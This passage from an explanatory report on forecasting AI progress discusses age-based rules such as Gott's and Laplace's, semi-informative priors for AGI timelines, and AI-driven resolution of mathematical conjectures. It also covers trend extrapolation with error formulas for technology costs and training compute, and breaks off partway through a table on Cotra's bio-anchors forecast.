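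The physicist Carlton Caves made a similar objection using dogs. Gott's rule would give a 12-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24, but dogs rarely live that long. *Physicist Refuses To Bet on the Dogs* (Guinnessy and Rodgers, 2000) reports that Caves offered Gott a bet on the lifespans of six dogs and Gott declined.

The balance also depends on asking at a random moment in the thing's life, which forecasters seldom do. People tend to ask how long an AI trend will last just after someone publishes it or when it starts to look shaky.

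### Events that have not happened yet

Similar mathematics applies to the wait for something that has never happened, because the wait is also a run that may end. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success, and assumed that every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand. If an event has failed to happen in all n trials so far, his rule of succession gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) on the next one. This is the base rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

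*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. People usually date the start of AI research to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020. The rule then gives a 1/66, or 1.5%, chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

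Davidson rejects this estimate because, by the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Counting in months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about the problem had changed.

The proposed remedy is to replace the 50% with a *first-trial probability* based on how long similar projects have taken. If this is 1/N, and n years have passed without success, then in the version Davidson mostly uses

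chance within the next m years = m/(N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule sets N to 2, which gives 16/81, or about 20%. Davidson prefers an N of 300, which gives 16/379, or about 4%, but this is a judgement based on several weak reference classes. One contains 11 large scientific and technological achievements, which took a median of 75 years. Another contains famous mathematical conjectures, each with about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year.

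The start date is another judgement. One could start the count in about 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols, or in 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. The formula gives these chances of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

| First-trial probability | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
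| 1/2 (Laplace) | 4% | 20% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 3% | 9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 2% | 4% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The choice of start date changes the estimate by a factor of ten under Laplace's rule, but it hardly matters when the first-trial probability is 1/1000. Someone who expected the project to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains two alternatives to using a calendar year as the trial. A trial can instead be a 1% increase in either the total years of work by AI researchers or the largest amount of compute used to train a model. Both were growing fast, so there are many more trials in the years to 2036 under these definitions, which raise the central estimate from 4% to 8% and 15% respectively. Davidson combined all three definitions, allowed some chance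 that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

By design, the method uses no evidence about how close researchers are to success. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the calendar version counts six more failures, and its estimate for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. AI improved enormously in those six years, but the formula gives the same estimate as it would have after six years without any progress. That estimate can serve as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about AI's progress since 1956, but a forecaster with access to benchmark scores has to adjust it substantially.

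### A six-year-old trend

METR's first time-horizon trend started in 2019, so it was about six years old when METR published it in March 2025. Under the median rule, it then had a 6/7 (86%) chance of lasting at least another year and a 50% chance of lasting between 2 and 18 more years.

Later analysis dates the end of that slope to 2024, so it was already over when METR published it. This isn't strong evidence against the rule. In early 2024, when the trend was about five years old, the rule would have given it a 1 in 6 chance of ending within a year. The mistake was applying the rule to a trend that had already ended. The rule assumes the trend is still going, which nobody can tell from the latest few data points.

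A forecaster can allow for this delay. Suppose the data in March 2025 could confirm only that the trend had been intact a year earlier, at age five. The chance that it would last until March 2026, at age seven, would then be 5/7, or 71%, instead of 86%. The trend's age is also uncertain, because METR's series begins in 2019 and the trend may have begun earlier.

### Long-open mathematical problems

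Mathematics offers a better test because it has many problems with known starting dates and clear endings. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to how often prime numbers occur, dates from 1859. Under the median rule, at the start of 2026 it had about a 0.6% chance of being resolved within a year and an even chance of staying open until the 2190s.

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal collected conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians posed and settled them. The share still open fell by half about every 117 years, which means that roughly 0.6% of the open conjectures were settled each year, whatever their age. These data therefore show no Lindy effect. The median rule would give a ten-year-old conjecture a 9% chance of being settled in the next year, compared with about 0.6% based on the data. The two estimates nearly match for the Riemann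 hypothesis only because it happened to be about the age at which the rule also gives 0.6%. The data have biases, since old conjectures may be easier to remember if someone solved them, and unusually hard ones may become more famous.

Then several famous problems were solved within six months. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry question from 1946. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) in August and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of computer-checked code. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently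 speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

Multiplying the small chances for the three named problems gives odds of around one in a million, but this doesn't refute the rule, because the problems were picked after they were solved. Mathematics has thousands of open problems, and even at 0.6% each, some will be solved every year and look astonishing afterwards. OpenAI's ten results in August have the same weakness, because the company selected them from a larger number of attempts.

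A list drawn up in advance avoids this. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven Millennium problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Six were still open at the start of 2026. If we count their age from 2000, the median rule gives each a 1 in 27 chance of being solved within a year. If they are independent, the chance that two or more are solved in that year is about 2%, or about 0.05% at Bergal's rate of 0.6%. These probabilities are much higher than one in a million, but still low enough to suggest that something was wrong with the rule.

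The Riemann hypothesis is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because it may have been close to being proved without AI. Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier. The mathematicians are still working through it.

A larger sample came on 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports the number of attempts, which the August announcement lacked. The model attempted about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372, of which OpenAI counted 63%, or about 234, as full solutions. (Williams gives a total of 706 results, but not the number of attempts.) At 0.6% a year, 4,000 problems would produce about 24 solutions in a year. The median rule gives a higher figure, because most open problems are younger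 than the Riemann hypothesis. If all 4,000 had been open for 40 years, it would give about 98. Hindsight can't explain the gap, although OpenAI may have chosen problems that suited its model. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* has since made a stricter test possible, with a fixed list of 68 problems and a budget of $300 per problem for each AI system.

The rule wrongly treated each problem's chance of being solved as independent, when one new method raised that chance for thousands of problems at once. The method wasn't limited to one company's model. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a commentator notes that two other models, including Anthropic's Fable, had since proved one of the August results through their ordinary chat interfaces, though they had the advantage of being given a problem already known to be solvable.

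A hypothetical example shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose each of the six Millennium problems has a 0.6% chance of being solved in an ordinary year, but there is a 5% chance that a new method raises this to 20% for all of them. The possibility of a new method raises the chance for any one problem only from 0.6% to 1.6%, but it raises the chance that two or more are solved in the same year from 0.05% to 1.8%, about 33-fold. If one is solved, the chance that such a method exists rises from 5% to 64%, and the chance for each of the others rises to about 13%. A forecaster who reasoned this way would have raised the odds on the Riemann hypothesis after May and again after September, while the age-based rule kept them at 0.6% until the day of the proof.

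Calendar age was also a poor measure of how hard people had tried to solve a problem. A problem can stay open for decades because many experts have failed to solve it or because few have looked at it. Scientific American reported that language models' early help with Paul Erdős's math problems was mostly a kind of literature search, though in many cases the models also combined existing theorems into new or better solutions. Some of those problems had stayed open partly because nobody had combined the existing results.

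### When age is worth using

Age best predicts how much longer something will last when things of its kind vary widely in durability and it has already faced the threats it will face in the future. The transformer fits this description fairly well. Researchers have spent years proposing replacements, so its survival is some evidence that it is hard to beat. It would fit less well if AI systems began to design and test alternatives much faster than people can, because one year would then contain many more attempts than any past year. The forecaster could count attempts instead of years, as Davidson did with researcher-years and compute, but this assumes that a new attempt is no more likely to succeed than an old one.

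Things that wear out or fill up become more likely to end soon as they age. A two-year-old AI benchmark, for example, is probably close to saturation, but the median rule gives it an even chance of lasting two more years. Forecasters who have the lifespans of similar things, as they do here, should use those instead of the rule. If the hazard rate is constant and well known, as it appeared to be for conjectures before 2026, knowing the age doesn't improve the forecast.

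Ord considers the rule a good starting estimate when the forecaster knows little besides age, but advises caution with its extreme predictions. In March 2025, the rule's median estimate was that METR's slope would last another six years, which was at least a reasonable guess. But it also gave the slope a 1% chance of lasting until it was 600 years old.

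## Extrapolating a technology trend and stating the error

A trend's age gives a rough estimate of the chance that it will continue, but forecasters usually also want to know the quantity's value in five or ten years. Extrapolating the trend estimates that value, and simple mathematics gives the likely size of the error. Most tests of these extrapolations and error estimates use the costs of ordinary products, from beer to transistors, because their records are long enough to check forecasts made many years ahead.

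### A random walk with drift

Technologies tend to improve by a roughly constant percentage each year. A product that gets 10% cheaper every year drops by $10 when it costs $100 but by only $1 when it costs $10. Its price follows a flattening curve on an ordinary chart and a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. The calculation therefore uses the natural logarithms of the values, and a change of −0.10 in the logarithm is a fall of about 10%.

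Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a *random walk with drift*:

log of next year's cost = log of this year's cost + μ + surprise

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and it is negative when costs are falling. The surprises average zero and have a standard deviation of K, so about two-thirds of them are within K of zero.

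In this model, an unusually large fall in cost this year lowers the forecast for every later year. A line fitted through all the past data instead predicts that the cost will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond got more accurate forecasts on average from the random walk, especially over short periods, so a forecaster should normally start from the latest value rather than the fitted line.

To estimate the drift, subtract the first logarithm from the last and divide by m, the number of yearly changes in between. For a forecast τ years ahead,

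forecast = latest cost × e^(μτ)

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The variance is the square of the typical error, measured in logarithms. The first term in the brackets, τ, comes from future surprises. These partly cancel out, so the typical error from four years of surprises is twice that from one year, rather than four times. The second term, τ²/m, comes from not knowing the true drift. An estimate of the drift from m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and the same mistake repeats every year, so the variance it adds after τ years is τ² times as large. With ten years of changes, the two sources contribute equally to a ten-year forecast, and beyond ten years the mistake in the drift matters more.

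When Farmer and Lafond backtested the formula, the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. They attribute this to surprises that run in the same direction from one year to the next, and they allow for it with a correlation parameter of 0.63. For long series and long forecasts, this multiplies the variance by about 1.9. The correction is partly ad hoc, because they chose 0.63 to match the observed errors. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, which would have left the ranges too narrow.

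### A worked example

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in price, with an average of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15. The bracketed part of the error formula is 17 + 17²/33 = 25.8, and multiplying it by K² gives a variance of 0.58. The full correction for correlated surprises raises the variance to 1.07. The typical error is the square root of that, 1.03.

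A 95% range extends about two typical errors on either side of the central forecast. Because the errors are in logarithms, the forecaster multiplies the central forecast by e^(1.96 × 1.03), or about 7.6, to get the top of the range and divides by it to get the bottom. The same steps for other years give this table.

| Year | Central forecast per watt | 95% range | Chance of costing at least as much as in 2013 |
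|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.00 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20 to $1.25 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.26 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5% |

The forecast for 2030 covers a very wide range of prices but gives a fairly high probability that the price will be lower than in 2013, because the expected fall grows faster than the error over this period. The correction matters here too, since without it the 5% in the last row would be about 1%.

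The method can also estimate when one technology will overtake another. Suppose solar power starts three times as expensive as a rival whose cost has no trend. The projected costs cross after ln(3)/0.10, or about 11 years, when solar has a 50% chance of being cheaper. More noise in the rival's cost doesn't change that date, but it makes an early or late crossing more likely.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

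Intel co-founder Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more generally for the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. *Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aircraft production, is that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A forecaster needs only a date to use Moore's law, but must also estimate how much manufacturers will have produced by then to use Wright's law.

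*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) backtested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data, and repeated the test from every possible past date. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Wright's law and Moore's law perform alike because production usually grows at a steady percentage rate as well. In the solar panel data from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years and the price fell by 23% with each doubling, or about 11% a year. As long as production keeps growing at that rate, both laws give the same forecast. If production's growth rate doubled, Wright's law would predict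 a fall of about 21% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%.

Lafond and colleagues also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, across 51 technologies. Their test favoured it by using the actual future production figures. A forecaster would have to guess those figures and could easily lose the advantage. Wright's law is more useful for asking what would happen if a government or company increased production, but only if production causes costs to fall. Some of the causation may run the other way, since lower prices attract more buyers.

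AI researchers face a similar problem when they estimate algorithmic progress, for example by tracking how pretraining loss has fallen for a fixed amount of training compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that developers may choose how much compute to use based on how good their algorithms are. If the data don't fully record algorithm quality, researchers can mistake the effect of better algorithms for the effect of more compute, or the reverse.

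Someone using Wright's law must also decide whose production counts. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) backtested several versions on solar costs in different countries and rejected the one that forecast each country's costs from that country's production alone. *The structure of technological learning* examined equipment for making hydrogen from water and found that reasonable choices about whose production to count led to quite different forecasts, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of production. The error formula doesn't include this uncertainty because it assumes the forecaster has chosen the right model.

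### More variables did not help

Adding information has not reliably improved these forecasts. Nagy and colleagues tested a law that combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison. With short series, an extra variable often fits the noise. They suspect this is also why another law, which combined cumulative with annual production, did worse at long range.

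*Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) found something similar when predicting the years in which the best available performance would advance. A model with four measures of past advances made 2,393 predictions for 2005 to 2023. Adding 20 indicators about the products on the market made the rankings worse in most years, and the expanded model's higher probabilities overestimated the chance of an advance.

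Farmer and Lafond made most of their forecasts from only six years of cost data, to get as many tests as possible, but the errors shrank steadily as they lengthened the record to 17 years. If old trends had often become irrelevant, the extra years should have stopped helping or made the forecasts worse. For these technologies, the best practice was to use all the data.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Many of these overlap, so they amount to far fewer independent tests, but the researchers accounted for this by running the same procedure on simulated data. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the corrected formula predicted. Beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few of the series were long enough to test this.

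### Models against experts

A forecaster could also ask specialists. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) tested expert forecasts and four models based on Moore's and Wright's laws against 2019 costs, for six energy technologies that had both expert forecasts and cost data. The models' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies.

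Both groups were too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, the central forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 costs, even though no forecast covered more than ten years. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by new policies and by social and market forces. If so, the six results aren't independent, and the models' lead over the experts is weaker evidence than it looks.

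Batteries are a more extreme case. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts relevant to electric trucks, which pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The price reached that level in 2024. Experts can also be too optimistic about technology. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

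Experts may be more useful for rating a technology's design than for estimating its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method for technologies with too little history to extrapolate. Experts rate how complex a design is and how much it has to be adapted for each customer. The forecaster then uses older technologies with similar ratings as the reference class and takes the rate of improvement from them. When researchers tested this method on solar and wind power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

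### Grading published forecasts

Studies of old predictions show how well people forecast, but these predictions are harder to score than backtests of a rule. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), a panel of eight reviewers graded the list and judged fewer than 50% of the predictions good and timely. If "very likely" means at least an 80% chance, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident.

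About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communications already had in 1967. This only partly supports trend extrapolation, because trends in other fields were also visible. The economist John Kay points out that anyone who extrapolated the progress of transport, materials and drugs in 1966 would have expected far more than happened, and would have expected too little only in electronics.

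Older predictions did no better. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found that fewer than half of Americans' predictions from that period had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the specific field didn't help. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so assuming no change wasn't a safe default for this kind of question either.

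*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones, and quantitative methods more accurate than qualitative ones. But forecasts from experts were the most likely to come true eventually. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

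Some scores are much higher. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, graded predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and rated their accuracy as "quite high". In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), they put it at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. One reason may be that weapons take so long to develop. Kott writes in War on the Rocks that a major programme often takes about two decades to go from concept to first use, after ten or more years of basic science. A forecaster in the late 1990s could therefore have known about some of the weapons of 2020 that people were already working on.

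The measured accuracy of old predictions depends heavily on what counts as accurate. Suppose that of 100 predictions, 30 clearly came true, 30 clearly failed and 40 were too vague to tell. Counting only the clear successes gives a score of 30%, leaving out the vague predictions gives 50%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (New Space Economy, 2026) gives "Robotics will become more important" as an example of a prediction that almost any later event would confirm. It also describes a 2012 study by Carie Mullins, which accepted only forecasts that named a technology, an event and a time frame and were clear enough to compare with later evidence.

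Forecasters tend to grade themselves generously. The futurist blog Hinesight put the accuracy of its author and colleagues at about 67%, and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% of his own predictions were exactly right. Dan Luu, an independent grader, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Kurzweil's two scores may cover different predictions, but Luu also objects that Kurzweil rounds facts up in his predictions' favour.

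Even a strict percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of skill. A person can score 100% by predicting only near-certainties. Most published predictions also lack a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check calibration. The backtests avoid these problems because the rule makes a numerical forecast for every year, whether or not the answer looks easy.

### The technologies missing from the record

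The backtests have a different weakness, which is that the technologies were selected with hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and removed 13 (about 20%) that showed no statistically significant improvement over their whole history, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster working partway through that history couldn't have known which trends would last, so the test was easier than real forecasting.

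Nagy and colleagues were less selective, but they required at least ten years of continuous data, which excluded products that failed within a few years. Their data also come from published research, and researchers are more likely to study products that improved. Lafond and colleagues say their sample probably has a "strong sample bias" and suspect the same of early studies that found costs falling by 20% with each doubling of production.

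This selection, called *survivorship bias*, affects the drift more than the yearly noise. A forecaster can still learn from these studies how errors grow while a technology improves, but the studies understate the chance that the improvement will stop.

### When a trend bends

Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip can make each second, is the standard example of a trend that stopped. Intel's 8086 chip ran at 5 megahertz in 1978, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Speeds doubled about every 2.7 years over that period. Extrapolating that rate would have given more than 600 gigahertz in 2024, but the fastest desktop chips that year reached about 6 gigahertz because faster chips had become too hot to cool economically.

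The corrected error formula wouldn't have prevented this mistake. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies also tend to be noisier, and the relationship they fitted to cost data suggests a K of about 0.21 for clock speed. With that value, the formula would have given about a 0.4% chance of speeds as low as those in 2024. A forecast of no change would have been wrong by a factor of only 1.6, even though it would have followed 26 years of steady growth.

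Total computing power still grew after 2004, because manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors on each chip. Forecasting computing power from clock speed alone would have been the same mistake as judging language models before 2026 only by OpenAI's pretraining loss.

Aircraft speed is different because no other measure of speed took over. Record speeds rose from tens of kilometres an hour in the first decade of the twentieth century to more than 3,500 in 1976, but today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor. Faster flight used too much fuel and made too much noise for most airlines and passengers to want it.

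Trends can also reverse or speed up. The cost of building coal-fired power stations fell for decades, then started to rise around 1980. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching cargo into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but that a statistical test suggests faster progress since about 2010. Other apparent breaks turn out to be temporary. Solar panel prices rose for several years in the 2000s because of expensive materials, then began falling again.

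Farmer and Lafond's data include several such breaks, and their formula still predicted the overall size of the errors. They conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. That is true across a large set of mostly slow-moving industrial products, but accuracy on average doesn't help someone forecasting a single technology if its trend breaks.

### What a forecaster can use for AI

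The basic procedure works for any AI measure that grows by percentages. The forecaster takes logarithms, starts from the latest value, uses the whole record unless there is good evidence of a break, and gives a range that widens with time. Roughly doubling the formula's variance is also sensible, since nothing suggests that surprises in AI are more independent than those in chemicals or solar panels. The exact widths of the ranges are harder to transfer to AI than the procedure is.

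The most obvious difficulty is that AI series are short. METR's record of time horizons begins in 2019 and covers about seven years. For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracketed term in the error formula is 10 + 100/7, or 24.3, compared with 13.0 for the 33-year solar series. More than half of the variance in the METR forecast comes from not knowing the true drift. Testing more models from the same seven years doesn't help much, because the estimate of the drift depends only on the first and last values. Extra data points mainly improve the estimate of K.

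This also makes the quality of the last measurement very important. In the model, the latest value is known exactly, as a market price more or less is. The 12-hour time horizon that overtook Cotra's forecast had a very wide confidence interval, and a forecast that starts from it carries that uncertainty into every later year. When measurements are this imprecise, it is safer to start from an average of recent results or a fitted line, even though the random walk did better on costs.

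AI is also improving faster than anything in the cost data. A seven-month doubling time is a drift of about 1.2 a year, compared with 0.84 for DNA sequencing, the fastest of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. DNA sequencing had a K of 0.83, so its yearly changes were extremely uneven. Time horizons may be steadier, but the record is too short to check. Time-horizon trends also usually track the best model so far, so they can stay level or jump but cannot fall, whereas the random walk allows setbacks.

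Finally, Nagy and colleagues accepted a series only if its unit stayed the same throughout, as a kilowatt-hour of electricity did from 1980 to 2010. Few AI measures come close to this standard, apart from physical quantities such as training compute. Most benchmarks saturate long before they have ten years of data. Indices such as the ECI can run for longer, but if their scale is uneven, as Fithian found for METR's tasks, a bend in the trend may come from the tests rather than the models.

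## Forecasting the computing power used for AI

The best-known trend line for training compute would have been wrong by a factor of about 16,000 within just over seven years, even though training compute ought to be one of the easier AI quantities to extrapolate. Its unit never changes, it has no maximum, and companies order chips and buildings long before they use them.

### From a 3.4-month doubling to a six-month one

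In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year. The series ran from AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made deep learning popular, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind that used 300,000 times as much compute. Amodei and Hernandez gave no figure for any later year, writing only that "as long as this trend continues", people should prepare for systems far beyond those of 2018.

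Training AlphaGo Zero took about 2 × 10^23 operations. Doubling that every 3.4 months from May 2018, when the post appeared, gives about 3 × 10^32 operations by December 2026, after 30 doublings. The largest training run on Epoch AI's list in September 2026 was Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at roughly 5 × 10^26 operations. The trend line is about 500,000 times too high.

In 2022 Jaime Sevilla, now Epoch AI's director, and colleagues repeated the exercise with 123 systems instead of 15 and divided the history into eras. Before about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months. The doubling time fell to about six months with deep learning. From late 2015 a group of models appeared that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and compute for this group doubled only about every ten months. A forecaster in 2022 could therefore plausibly have extrapolated from either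 the six-month or the ten-month doubling time.

Grok 4's release date is a fair point for scoring all of these forecasts. The 2022 forecasts below start from Megatron-Turing NLG, a Microsoft and Nvidia language model that took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations to train.

| Date of forecast | Rule | Forecast for July 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | No change | 2 × 10^23 | 2,500 times too low |
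| May 2018 | Doubling every two years (Moore's law) | 2 × 10^24 | 200 times too low |
| May 2018 | Doubling every 3.4 months | 8 × 10^30 | 16,000 times too high |
| February 2022 | Doubling every 10 months | 2 × 10^25 | 24 times too low |
| February 2022 | Doubling every 5.7 months | 2 × 10^26 | 3 times too low |

A forecaster in 2018 would have done better by assuming no change than by extending the trend line, and better still by using Moore's law, but all three forecasts would have been poor. The steeper of the 2022 slopes did well. Its error is about as large as the uncertainty over the true figure, because estimates of xAI's largest run have ranged from 10^26 to 10^27.

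Later estimates have stayed close to that growth rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates growth of 4.1-fold a year for notable models since 2010, or a doubling about every six months. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year (90% range: four- to sixfold), or a doubling about every five months.

If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, someone would have completed a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations by September 2026, but Grok 4's was still the largest known. Either growth has slowed or the developers of bigger models haven't released enough information for outsiders to estimate their size.

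### Why the first slope did not last

Part of the problem was the choice of systems. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes OpenAI's criteria, which required a result to be relatively well known, to use a lot of compute for its time and to come with enough detail for an estimate. These criteria select outliers, and an outlier at the end of a short series greatly distorts the trend. A 300,000-fold increase is 18 doublings, or one every 3.3 months over about five years, so a line through only the first and last systems has nearly the published slope. If AlphaGo Zero, the last system, had used a tenth as much compute, the doubling time would have been four months. A forecast for seven years later would then have been about 240 times lower, tenfold because of the lower starting point and 24-fold because of the gentler slope.

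The early growth was also unusually easy. AlexNet trained on two graphics chips (GPUs) for less than a week. Going from two chips to several hundred required better software and a modest budget, but the chips already existed. Later growth needed things nobody had built yet. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait at roughly zero for renting up to $30 million of GPUs, half a year for buying up to $1 billion of them, one to two years for a $3 billion data centre, and two to three years for a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion.

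Within weeks, Carey (2018) asked in *Interpreting AI compute trends* how long this "astoundingly fast" growth could last. If compute per dollar improves by 40% a year, 11.5-fold annual growth in compute requires spending to rise about eightfold a year. At that rate, spending of $3 million on a training run in 2018 would have grown to about $14 billion in 2022 and more than $900 billion in 2024.

The trend stopped holding almost as soon as OpenAI published it. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* found that the computing power used in the largest training runs less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Extending that slower growth from 2021 would have worked no better, because it implied perhaps one more doubling by mid-2025 and the actual increase was more than a thousandfold.

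### Limits that people expected sooner

In January 2022, Lohn and Musser of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued in *AI and Compute* that the growth OpenAI had described "cannot be sustained for long" and that a slowdown might already have begun. Their first reasons, in CSET's summary, were the expense of training and the limited supply of AI chips. They also thought that coordinating so many processors in one run would become difficult.

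They were right that 11.5-fold growth was over, but their own figures supported a better forecast. They noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model, which is a doubling about every five months over nearly eight years, including the stall. Extending this trend from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gives about 2 × 10^27 operations for July 2025. That is four times too high, which is respectable for a forecast five years ahead. A reader who instead expected compute to level off would have missed a 400-fold rise in the compute used for the largest known training run between early 2022 and mid-2025. A later CSET paper, *Summary of Scaling AI*, still described demand for the largest models as slowing.

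The change was mostly in spending. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Neither electricity nor the supply of text has stopped growth, although Epoch AI reports that the power needed by the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every year. Developers can train on the same text more than once or have models write more of it, though nobody knows how much more growth these methods can support.

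All this is a reason to distrust predictions that growth is about to hit a limit, but not to conclude that there are no limits. A forecaster who says a rate of growth can't last should also say what rate will replace it. In 2022 it was correct to predict growth slower than 11.5-fold a year, but that prediction was compatible with everything from stagnation to the fivefold growth that followed.

### How one parameter moved a forecast by decades

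Most people who forecast compute want to know what it will lead to. In 2020 Cotra published a report, usually called *biological anchors*, that estimated when developers could afford to train AGI. The anchors were guesses at how much compute that would take, based on quantities such as the computation in a human brain. Cotra averaged five of them and asked when growth would close the gap. Growth here means growth in *effective compute*, which counts both the operations that developers can afford and the efficiency of their algorithms. At a steady rate,

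years to wait = log(compute needed ÷ compute available) ÷ log(growth per year)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares the assumptions in Cotra's report with what followed. Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, but ignored the length of training runs, which grew. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra assumed would improve by about 30% a year. Epoch AI later estimated that it improved by 200% a year, or threefold. Overall, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

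The review describes the distance to cover as about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of 10^12. Putting that into the formula shows how much each correction matters. (The 2.8 in the table is what Cotra's total implies for compute alone.)

| Growth in compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Combined | Years for a 10^12-fold increase | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (Cotra) | 1.3× (Cotra) | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
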